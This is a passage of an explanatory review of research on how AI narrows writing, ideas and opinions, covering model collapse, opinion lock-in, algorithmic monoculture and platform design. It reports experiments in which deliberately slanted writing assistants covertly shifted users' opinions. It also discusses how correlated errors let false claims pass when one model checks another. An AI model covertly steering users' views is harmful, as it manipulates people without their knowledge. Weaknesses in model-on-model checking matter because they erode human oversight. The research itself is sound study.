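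Some of these words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, and the mix of news sites in the data may have changed. Greater use of AI-style words also doesn't necessarily mean less variety. If journalists who nearly always wrote "said" now sometimes write "emphasised", their verbs have become more varied. Juzek cites another study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation, and cautions that the results do not show that languages are becoming more similar overall.

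Some writers may avoid words that readers associate with AI. The best-known example is "delve", which became much more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT's release. Its growth reversed after researchers identified it as a sign of AI text, according to *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025). Writers may have begun to avoid the word, or newer models may have used it less. Juzek notes that less famous words that models favour have continued to spread, so people may be removing only the signs of AI they recognise.

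A writer who avoids "delve" does not recover the ideas they would have had without AI. But people could go further and develop distinctive voices in response to uniform writing, and the effect might then level off. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports on an opinion paper in which University of Southern California researchers warn that this homogenisation could reduce humanity's collective wisdom if it continues unchecked. Whether it will continue is uncertain, because chatbots have been widely used for only about four years.

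### Has AI narrowed science?

Studies of science cover two uses of AI, analysing data and helping with writing. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, mainly studied the first. They searched 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, and found about 311,000 that used AI. Most of these used older forms of machine learning, not chatbots.

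In one study, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But their papers collectively covered a narrower range of content. The researchers represented each paper's content as a point in an embedding space and measured how widely samples of papers spread. Samples of papers that used AI spread 4.63 per cent less widely than samples of other papers. AI users tended to work in areas with plenty of data, which may explain the difference.

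Science as a whole has not necessarily become 4.63 per cent narrower, because AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total and new papers on popular topics do not remove existing work on other topics. Science would narrow if AI drew researchers away from subjects with little data. This is plausible given the advantages in publications and citations, but comparing the two kinds of paper cannot establish it.

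*Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues, based on data ending in 2019, in which papers that used AI were more novel. This can be compatible with the findings of Hao and colleagues, because papers can each combine ideas in new ways and still concentrate on the same few subjects.

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined grant proposals to the two main American funders of research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much of each proposal's summary AI had written or modified, and measured how much its content differed from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year.

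Proposals with more signs of AI use were less distinctive. Among projects that won NSF funding, an increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop of about 5 places out of 100 in a ranking by distinctiveness. For the NIH, the drop was about 4 places. The analysis compared each scientist's proposals with one another, so the result is not simply due to conventional researchers using AI more.

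To test whether AI had changed only the wording, Qian and colleagues also had a model rewrite summaries from 2021. This hardly changed how distinctive the summaries were, so the difference seems to lie in the projects themselves. But scientists might use AI more often when they have a safe, conventional project to describe, in which case AI would not be the cause of the difference.

At the NIH, the same increase in AI use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. The researchers found no such link at the NSF. If AI contributed to the higher success rate at the NIH, scientists would have a reason to keep using it even if it made their proposals more like recently funded ones.

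### Whose style prevails?

When people's writing becomes more alike, they may all be moving towards a shared style, or some may be adopting the style of others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. All of them wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some had an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words at a time.

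Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 when written without AI and 0.54 when written with it. Each group's writing moved towards the other's, but the larger shift was towards the American style. AI brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to American essays written without AI, and American essays 0.12 standard deviations closer to Indian essays written without AI.

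A simple program correctly identified a writer's country in 90.6 per cent of cases when people wrote without AI and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with it. For the emails, which contained few obvious references to either culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Corrected grammar did not explain the change, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

The tool's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Writers often ignored these suggestions. Three Indian participants chose sushi with AI and none did without it, but the share who chose Christmas hardly changed. The researchers saw clearer differences in how people described Indian subjects. Essays about Diwali written without AI often mentioned worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those written with AI more often described sweets,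 gifts and family gatherings, which could apply to many festivals.

AI also led the Indian participants to use a wider range of words in each essay, about as wide as the Americans used, so the two groups became more alike even though individual essays became more varied. The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI. The researchers also treated every pair of essays as a separate observation, although the same people's essays appeared in many pairs, so the results are less certain than their statistical tests suggest.

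Scientific papers may also be becoming more alike. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that AI-assisted papers from other countries became more similar to American scientific writing after ChatGPT's release, with no sign of the trend beforehand. The change was small, partly because the papers were already very similar.

Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict personal traits such as age, gender and political affiliation from people's writing, then tried the same programs on versions that AI had rewritten. For political affiliation, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score 0.49. The programs also became more likely to classify a writer as older, male or a Democrat. Part of the decline may have occurred because the programs had not been trained on AI-edited text, and human readers might not make the same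 mistakes.

### Do opinions move too?

Autocomplete tools can also influence users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. They were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, as Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Their answers to a survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had also shifted towards the assistant's side.

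Several of the same researchers, including Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, then ran two more experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, those with an assistant that favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect.

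About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. In the Amsterdam experiment on bicycle-sharing, students' opinions moved slightly towards what they had written. Something similar may have happened here if the suggestions influenced what people wrote in their own words. The suggestions may also have made arguments for one side easier to remember. The researchers did not design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

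In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. People who wrote with the biased assistant again shifted towards its side, while the opinions of those without an assistant did not change. Most people thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

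These experiments are good evidence that a slanted assistant can change opinions, at least briefly, but weaker evidence of homogenisation. If one person starts at 2 on the scale and another at 4, and an assistant moves both up by half a point, they disagree as much as before. Opinions would become more alike if most people used assistants with the same slant and those who disagreed with it moved furthest, while assistants with opposite slants could make their users disagree more.

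The researchers also deliberately slanted the assistants, so ordinary assistants may influence people less. But a chatbot may not need a deliberate slant to bring people's views closer together, since ordinary conversations did so in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

In Naaman's second experiment, some people received a warning about the bias before they wrote and others an explanation afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Warnings have worked in other studies. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to change their minds. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training favoured the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning also made people less likely to adopt an AI system's mistakes when they sorted images of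 tissue samples.

The type of warning may matter, since people have a strong reason to resist a chatbot that they associate with their political opponents. People may also find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than a half-finished sentence that appears while they are writing.

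## Does the loss of variety build on itself over time?

Some text written with AI ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for new models. This could create a loop in which people take wording and ideas from a model, a later model learns from what they publish, and its suggestions are narrower than the earlier model's. Recommender systems have a similar loop, in which clicks on recommended items influence the next recommendations.

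### How rare content can vanish

Suppose a model learns from 100 texts, one of which tells a rare folk tale. The model copies the proportions perfectly, so each text it writes has a 1 per cent chance of telling the tale. It writes 100 new texts, and the next model learns only from these. The chance that none of them tells the tale is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The tale has about a 27 per cent chance of lasting for five generations. The chance would be about 10 per cent if the tale faced the same risk of being lost in every generation, but a generation sometimes produces two or three copies, which are harder to lose. Once the tale has vanished, no later model can learn it. If the process goes on for long enough, copies of a single text fill the whole collection.

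Training models on the output of earlier models is the simplest case of model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare content, from a late stage, in which their output hardly resembles the original data and often varies much less.

Real models also favour some outputs over others, which can speed up the loss. Suppose a model produces only two jokes, and training squares the odds between them in every generation. If the first model produces one joke 60 per cent of the time, the next three produce it 69, 84 and 96 per cent of the time.

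Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on the results. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably made the output even narrower. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round's training data, the models became only slightly worse.

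### Keeping the human text

If developers keep the original 100 texts and add each new batch to them, the folk tale stays in the training data. At worst, its share falls to 1 in 200 after one generation and 1 in 300 after two, and a later model may still produce more copies.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Later models got worse and worse at predicting the original kind of story when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but did as well as the first model or better when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, even if a model wrote it.

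The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If the first model's error is 1, the error after n generations is

replacing the data: n

adding to the data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations, the error is 10 with replacement and about 1.55 with accumulation. The second sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

Rare content can disappear even when average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When training data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

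Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all their old data, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use a stricter test and find that with even 1 per cent synthetic data, larger training sets can stop improving a model. This is compatible with the result for accumulated data, because an error can stay below a fixed limit without ever falling to the level purely human data would allow.

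The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models often benefited from AI-written paraphrases of existing text in one round of large-scale training, while newly generated textbook-style text often made them worse. We can't infer from one round what would happen after many. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that when data accumulates, collapse can be avoided under standard statistical assumptions even as the human share approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

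### When writers and assistants adapt to each other

Research on model collapse usually leaves people out of the loop. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who adapt to an assistant that may also adapt to them. They describe a style by how often it uses each linguistic feature, such as a word or a type of sentence. In each round, writer i's style p and the assistant's style q change as follows:

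new pᵢ = (1 − α) pᵢ + α [(1 − λ) rᵢ + λ qᵢ]

new qᵢ = β qᵢ + (1 − β) [ρ × new pᵢ + (1 − ρ) × P]

Here r is the style the writer would prefer, which never changes, and P is the average of all the writers' new styles. The other symbols are numbers between 0 and 1. Writers adapt at speed α, and λ is how strongly the assistant influences them. The assistant keeps a share β of its old style at each update, and ρ is the degree of personalisation. If β is 1, the assistant never learns from anyone. If β is below 1 and ρ is 0, all writers share one assistant that learns from all of them.

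Suppose Ann would like to begin 80 per cent of her contrasting sentences with "however" and Ben only 20 per cent. The assistant starts at 90 per cent, and λ is 0.5. The table shows where the two writers end up:

| Assistant | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never updated | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| Shared, learns from both | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Half personalised (ρ = 0.5) | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Fully personalised (ρ = 1) | 80 | 20 | 60 |

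A shared assistant halves the gap whether or not it learns from its users. Learning only moves the style they converge on, from the assistant's original 90 per cent to the writers' own average of 50. In general, if all writers feel the same pull, the assistant multiplies the original gap by

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

with ρ set to 0 for a shared assistant. Variety therefore survives best when the assistant exerts little pull or learns mainly from the individual it serves. In simulations with 100 writers, the researchers' measure of diversity ended at about 0.057 without personalisation and 0.171 with full personalisation.

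The loss of variety doesn't build on itself in this model because r never changes, so each writer keeps returning to the same preferred style. If a new generation instead grew up preferring the styles around it, the loss would compound. With the assistant fixed at 90 per cent, successors to Ann and Ben who preferred 85 and 55 would end up at 87.5 and 72.5, halving the gap again.

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose how far to conform to a fixed shared assistant. Suppose sounding like the assistant is worth b, giving up one's own style costs c, and being distinguishable from others is worth θ. If b is greater than 2θ, then in the simplest case

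each writer chooses λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

the best choice for the group is λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose 0.67, but they would be better off as a group at 0.5. They conform too much because each ignores how their own distinctiveness helps others stand out. At 0.5, the group would be 2.25 times as diverse by the measure used here. None of these numbers comes from real writers, and the model covers style but not ideas.

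### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, describes knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, together with a growing belief that what is missing has little value. In a small example of what might go missing, two language models each listed twenty languages 100 times. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian.

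In Peterson's simulation, knowledge is a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn from the full curve, to learn more cheaply from an AI system that covers a little over half of it, or not to learn at all. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the last 100 things anyone learned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate's distance from the true curve was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50 per cent cheaper.

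People in the simulation could resist this narrowing, because neglected ideas became more valuable to whoever found them. The sooner people noticed this, the less knowledge narrowed. The narrowing kept getting worse only when new generations assumed that the knowledge they inherited was the full range. Without new generations, rare ideas became scarcer, but the distribution then stabilised. An AI system that left out only very rare ideas did little damage.

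*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes another way this could happen. When people work out a problem for themselves, they add a little to what their community knows. An AI system that gives good personal advice gives them less reason to make that effort. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a threshold, after which knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make when AI improves, which nobody measured for the model. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge itself.

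### Lock-in of opinions

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that people and models could make one another overconfident. A user tells a model an opinion, the model learns from it, and the user later hears the opinion back and takes it for independent support. The user has then counted the same evidence twice, and it is counted again each time the cycle repeats.

In their mathematical model, users gather evidence about an unknown quantity and consult one AI system, which learns from all of them. Let m be the weight the system gives to each user's stated belief and u the weight each user gives to the system's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

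number of users × m × u > 1

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. The condition is harder to meet if the system averages its users' beliefs. Each user then has a weight of 0.01, and lock-in requires u to be above 1, which means users would have to trust the system more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people held opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising everyone's views. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and never received new evidence, so the setup made agreement likely.

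To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis estimated a loss of diversity, but the loss was statistically significant in only two.

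The researchers do not know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. An update could change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. The data also contain no direct evidence that the new versions absorbed opinions from users of the old ones.

### Which parts of the loop are visible?

The experiments on AI-assisted writing show that people take wording and ideas from models. The amount of AI text on the web is also growing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for errors by AI-text detectors. They estimate that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. The share was 11.6 per cent on the sites most central to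 the web's network of links and 27.5 per cent on the least central.

AI-generated text also seems to be narrowing what appears online. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified about 35 per cent of new websites as at least partly AI-written by mid-2025. They linked the increase in AI text to less variety in meaning, but found no significant loss of variety in style. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the study compared monthly samples of English-language sites, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

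Developers also train models on AI text, sometimes deliberately, as with the example answers for Olmo 3. It is harder to tell how much they take unintentionally from the web, because they filter their data and many keep it private. AI-text detectors would also miss some of the influence. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about its list in their own words.

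Models that search the web can pick up AI-generated text without being retrained. Wright and colleagues found that access to web pages increased the variety of models' claims by about 70 per cent, but they warn that this benefit could disappear if AI text comes to dominate those pages.

There is no clear sign so far that the loop has made the output of successive commercial models less varied. Wright and colleagues found a trend towards more varied claims, which is evidence against a rapid collapse, although better training could be hiding a slower loss.

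The best evidence of feedback involving real people comes from laboratory experiments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants, in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. The experiments tested judgements, not the variety of writing or ideas.

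Nobody has yet shown the whole loop, in which AI-influenced writing makes a later model narrower and that model then makes its users' work more alike. Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are best placed to look for such effects, because they can run randomised experiments and follow users for longer.

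## When does sameness do harm, and when is it useful?

Suppose five employers use software to screen job applicants, and each employer's program wrongly rejects a good applicant 20 per cent of the time. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000. If the employers share one program, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference appears only when someone compares decisions across employers.

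When decision-makers share the same program, it is called algorithmic monoculture. This can lead to the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which people fail with every decision-maker by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example, the shared program scores 0.2/0.00032 = 625, while independent programs would score 1.

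Employers who use different programs may still reject the same people if the programs were trained on the same data. Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of simple models to make predictions about people from credit and census records. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different records from the same population, although both kinds were about equally accurate. In the census data, the effect barely showed up in comparisons of racial groups, so an audit that checks only for group differences could miss it.

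Building programs on a shared large model had mixed effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, programs adapted from one large image model failed the same people less often than programs trained only on the photographs.

### Who loses out?

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes the harm of monoculture as a severe bottleneck, which can shut the same people out of many opportunities at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared program does not usually leave more people without jobs. If five employers have one job each and ten people apply, five people will be left without a job whichever programs the employers use, because an employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down the list. A shared program may change which five people miss out.

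This reply assumes a fixed number of places, each of which goes to one person. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion is more likely in other settings, and give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor. In a more everyday case, five websites share a spam filter that wrongly blocks a harmless post. The post disappears from all five, and no other post needs to take its place.

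In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated both situations with real résumés and 20 language models. In the first simulation, every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants, and one person could get any number of interviews. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When 20 firms each used a different language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

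The second simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. When all the firms used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better. This happens because a shared ranking gives the top applicants many offers to choose from, as Peng and Garg (2023) had predicted in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who could send more applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to get a job when the firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

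### How a better program can lead to worse hires

Monoculture can also harm the employers. Suppose two employers, taking turns in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. Each employer's own assessment identifies her half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. A program available to both employers identifies her 65 per cent of the time and otherwise also ranks at random.

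One of the two employers hires her 91.7 per cent of the time if both rely on their own assessments, but 88.3 per cent of the time if both use the more accurate program. When the program ranks her last, both employers pass her over, whereas a second independent assessment might have led one of them to hire her.

Each employer still has a reason to use the program. When both use their own assessments, each has about a 46 per cent chance of hiring her. An employer that switches to the program alone raises its chance to 52 per cent and lowers the other's to 42 per cent. The other can then raise its chance to 44 per cent by switching too, but this leaves both worse off than when they started.

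Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen no matter how accurate the employers' own assessments are. Their proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The employer that hires second must also do better when the first used a less accurate ranking.

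The loss is usually modest, because an accurate enough program is worth sharing. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single program could pool many independent assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, pooling produced slightly better hires than separate assessments, and both did better than an ordinary shared program. But pooling may be too expensive, since someone still has to make the separate assessments.

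### Language models' shared mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

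Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that faulty questions may also account for some of the agreement. Whatever the cause, a majority vote fails when most models give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

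Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how much a group of models adds to a single one. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when judging how pairs of sentences were related, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). Adding more models with similar correlation would not raise this above 2.6. The group was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 94 per cent for independent models of the same accuracy. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

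Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences. So some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models shared.

### When crowds are wise

Averaging many people's guesses works well when their mistakes cancel out. An identity called the diversity prediction theorem expresses this in terms of squared distances:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

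Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average guess is 105, which has a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650, and the diversity of their guesses, measured as the average squared distance from 105, is 625. If the two talk and change their guesses to 103 and 107, the average individual squared error falls to 29 and the diversity to 4. Both people are now more accurate, but the squared error of their average guess is still 25. An outsider would see two people who nearly agree, even though the true value now lies outside the range of their guesses.

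Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found a similar pattern among 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts such as the length of the Swiss–Italian border five times each, and earned money for accuracy. When they could see one another's estimates, the estimates converged strongly and the students became more confident, but the crowd's error fell only slightly. The crowd became a less reliable guide to how uncertain the answer was, but not less accurate, despite what the title might suggest.

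Later work disputes the idea that influence generally makes a crowd's estimates worse. Becker and Brackbill, in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that influence reliably improved estimates in decentralised networks, where no one has much more influence than anyone else. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that estimates worsened in centralised networks.

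That rule has exceptions. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four experiments with 2,885 people. Equal influence worked best when first guesses followed a bell curve, but unequal influence worked better when a few people guessed far too high. In the Zurich experiment, the average first guess for the border was 1,959 kilometres, although the true length is 734 and the middle guess was 300. Giving one person more weight can limit the effect of such extreme guesses, because that person is unlikely to be one of the few who made them. It helps more if the person is well informed. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) proves that influence improves a crowd's judgement when more accurate people have more influence.

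People can avoid copying one another's mistakes by answering separately at first. This does not help with language models, which already answer separately and still make the same mistakes.

### Minority voices and new ideas

Where there is no correct answer, convergence can still remove things people value. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and by default it wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. If nearly every story follows this pattern, male nurses and same-sex couples rarely appear, even though each story is unobjectionable by itself.

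Convergence may also reduce the supply of new ideas, which Hedden and Raghavan consider the best objection to monoculture. Suppose people choose between two treatments, and the better one fails in its first few trials. If everyone shares the same results and picks whichever treatment looks best, they may all abandon the better one. If several groups keep separate records, at least one is likely to continue using it and discover that it works. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, given enough time, separate groups identify the better option more often. However, a shared system can avoid the problem by deliberately testing uncertain options, as Google and Netflix do. Even a few users who like taking risks may be enough to prevent it.

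A third possible loss is information about the writer. The earlier experiments showed that AI assistance makes a writer's country and political affiliation harder to identify. This could make it harder for readers to judge where a text comes from and whose experience it reflects, but it could also protect some writers. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers underestimate candidates with non-native accents, and people whose writing sounds foreign may face similar prejudice.

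### Is homogenisation a safety problem?

Rios-Sialer argues that AI safety research should make homogenisation a central concern, partly because rare cases can matter a great deal. Unusual road situations determine whether a self-driving car is safe, and uncommon patterns can reveal weaknesses in computer security. A model that produces only typical cases is little help in preparing for these. Rios-Sialer also fears that many small losses of variety could gradually weaken people's ability to imagine alternatives and their influence over their own culture. This long-term argument is speculative, and the experiment with the nurse does not test it.

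Shared mistakes are a more immediate safety problem, because developers often use one model to check another. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 per cent of false claims, 1 per cent should get past both when their errors are independent, and 4.2 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

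Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether choosing models from different families prevents shared errors. They studied 15 openly available models, using small programs that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second kind of program, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Using a model from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

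Some errors that models share are easy to detect by checking for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, and this check cannot detect the mistake.

### The benefits of convergence

Much convergence is useful. If more people learn the correct dose of a medicine, beliefs about the dose become less varied, and patients are safer. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the facts that chatbots supplied also seem to have helped make people's choices more similar.

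Sometimes people benefit simply from doing the same thing as each other. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, though either side would do, and engineers can combine parts more easily if they use the same units. Shared vocabulary and grammar make it easier to understand strangers. An AI system that helps people write in a more standard style may therefore help their readers, even though it makes their texts more alike.

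Some variety is error. Training that removes wrong answers makes a model's output less varied, and few users would want those errors back. Developers also deliberately make models behave more uniformly when safety is at stake. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb in 99 per cent of conversations is more varied than one that always refuses, but also more dangerous.

Even the five independent screening programs produce variety partly by chance, since an applicant's success depends on which program makes a mistake. A single program would treat applicants more consistently, and Hedden and Raghavan note that it might also make discrimination easier to find and correct. But a fault in that program would affect every application until someone corrected it.

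### A test for harmful convergence

Whether sameness does harm depends partly on which alternatives are missing. Sameness is probably useful if those alternatives were errors, or if people benefit from making the same choice. If they were good answers for some people or purposes, losing them does harm, though better quality or lower prices may outweigh it.

Convergence is also less dangerous when someone with independent evidence can notice if the shared answer is wrong and the people it affects can choose an alternative. Doctors may all recommend the same dose, but researchers can keep testing it and a patient who reacts badly can get a different one. A spam filter that every website uses is more dangerous if nobody reviews its decisions, because a wrongly blocked writer has nowhere else to publish.

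The same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Someone who needs a metaphor for a birthday card loses little if a chatbot compares time to a river. But if 200 poets submit that same metaphor to a poetry anthology, the editor loses most of the variety the anthology was meant to offer.

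## Can platforms be designed to keep expression diverse?

A platform can change which reactions people see, how it orders posts and how much control users have over that order. Researchers have tested all three, but most studies measured hostility, helpfulness or time spent, so the effect on variety often has to be inferred.

### Hiding who likes a post

In June 2024, X made likes private, so that only a post's author could see who had liked it. People may avoid liking a controversial post if their friends or employer can see that they liked it. Private likes might therefore bring more approval to opinions that people hesitate to endorse in public.

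Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *When “Likers” Go Private*, tested this with 154,122 posts that 1,068 accounts made between eight weeks before the change and four weeks after it. They compared accounts that could be embarrassing to endorse, such as those of politicians, extremists and OnlyFans performers, with those of actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. Likes for the riskier accounts rose by an estimated 1 per cent relative to the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

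In a survey of 203 X users, respondents rated their willingness to like posts on controversial topics such as abortion and gun control about 3 to 5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when likes were private. The researchers suggest that people may not act on these intentions, or that a small number of very active or automated accounts give most of the likes.

X hid who liked a post but not how many people did. In the Music Lab experiment, showing counts without names made people's choices more alike, so hiding the counts might have a larger effect than hiding the names.

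### Adding or removing downvotes

In Konovalova and colleagues' simulations, adding a dislike count made extreme posts much less common. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of real downvotes, in which Deolankar, Fong and Sriram followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days.

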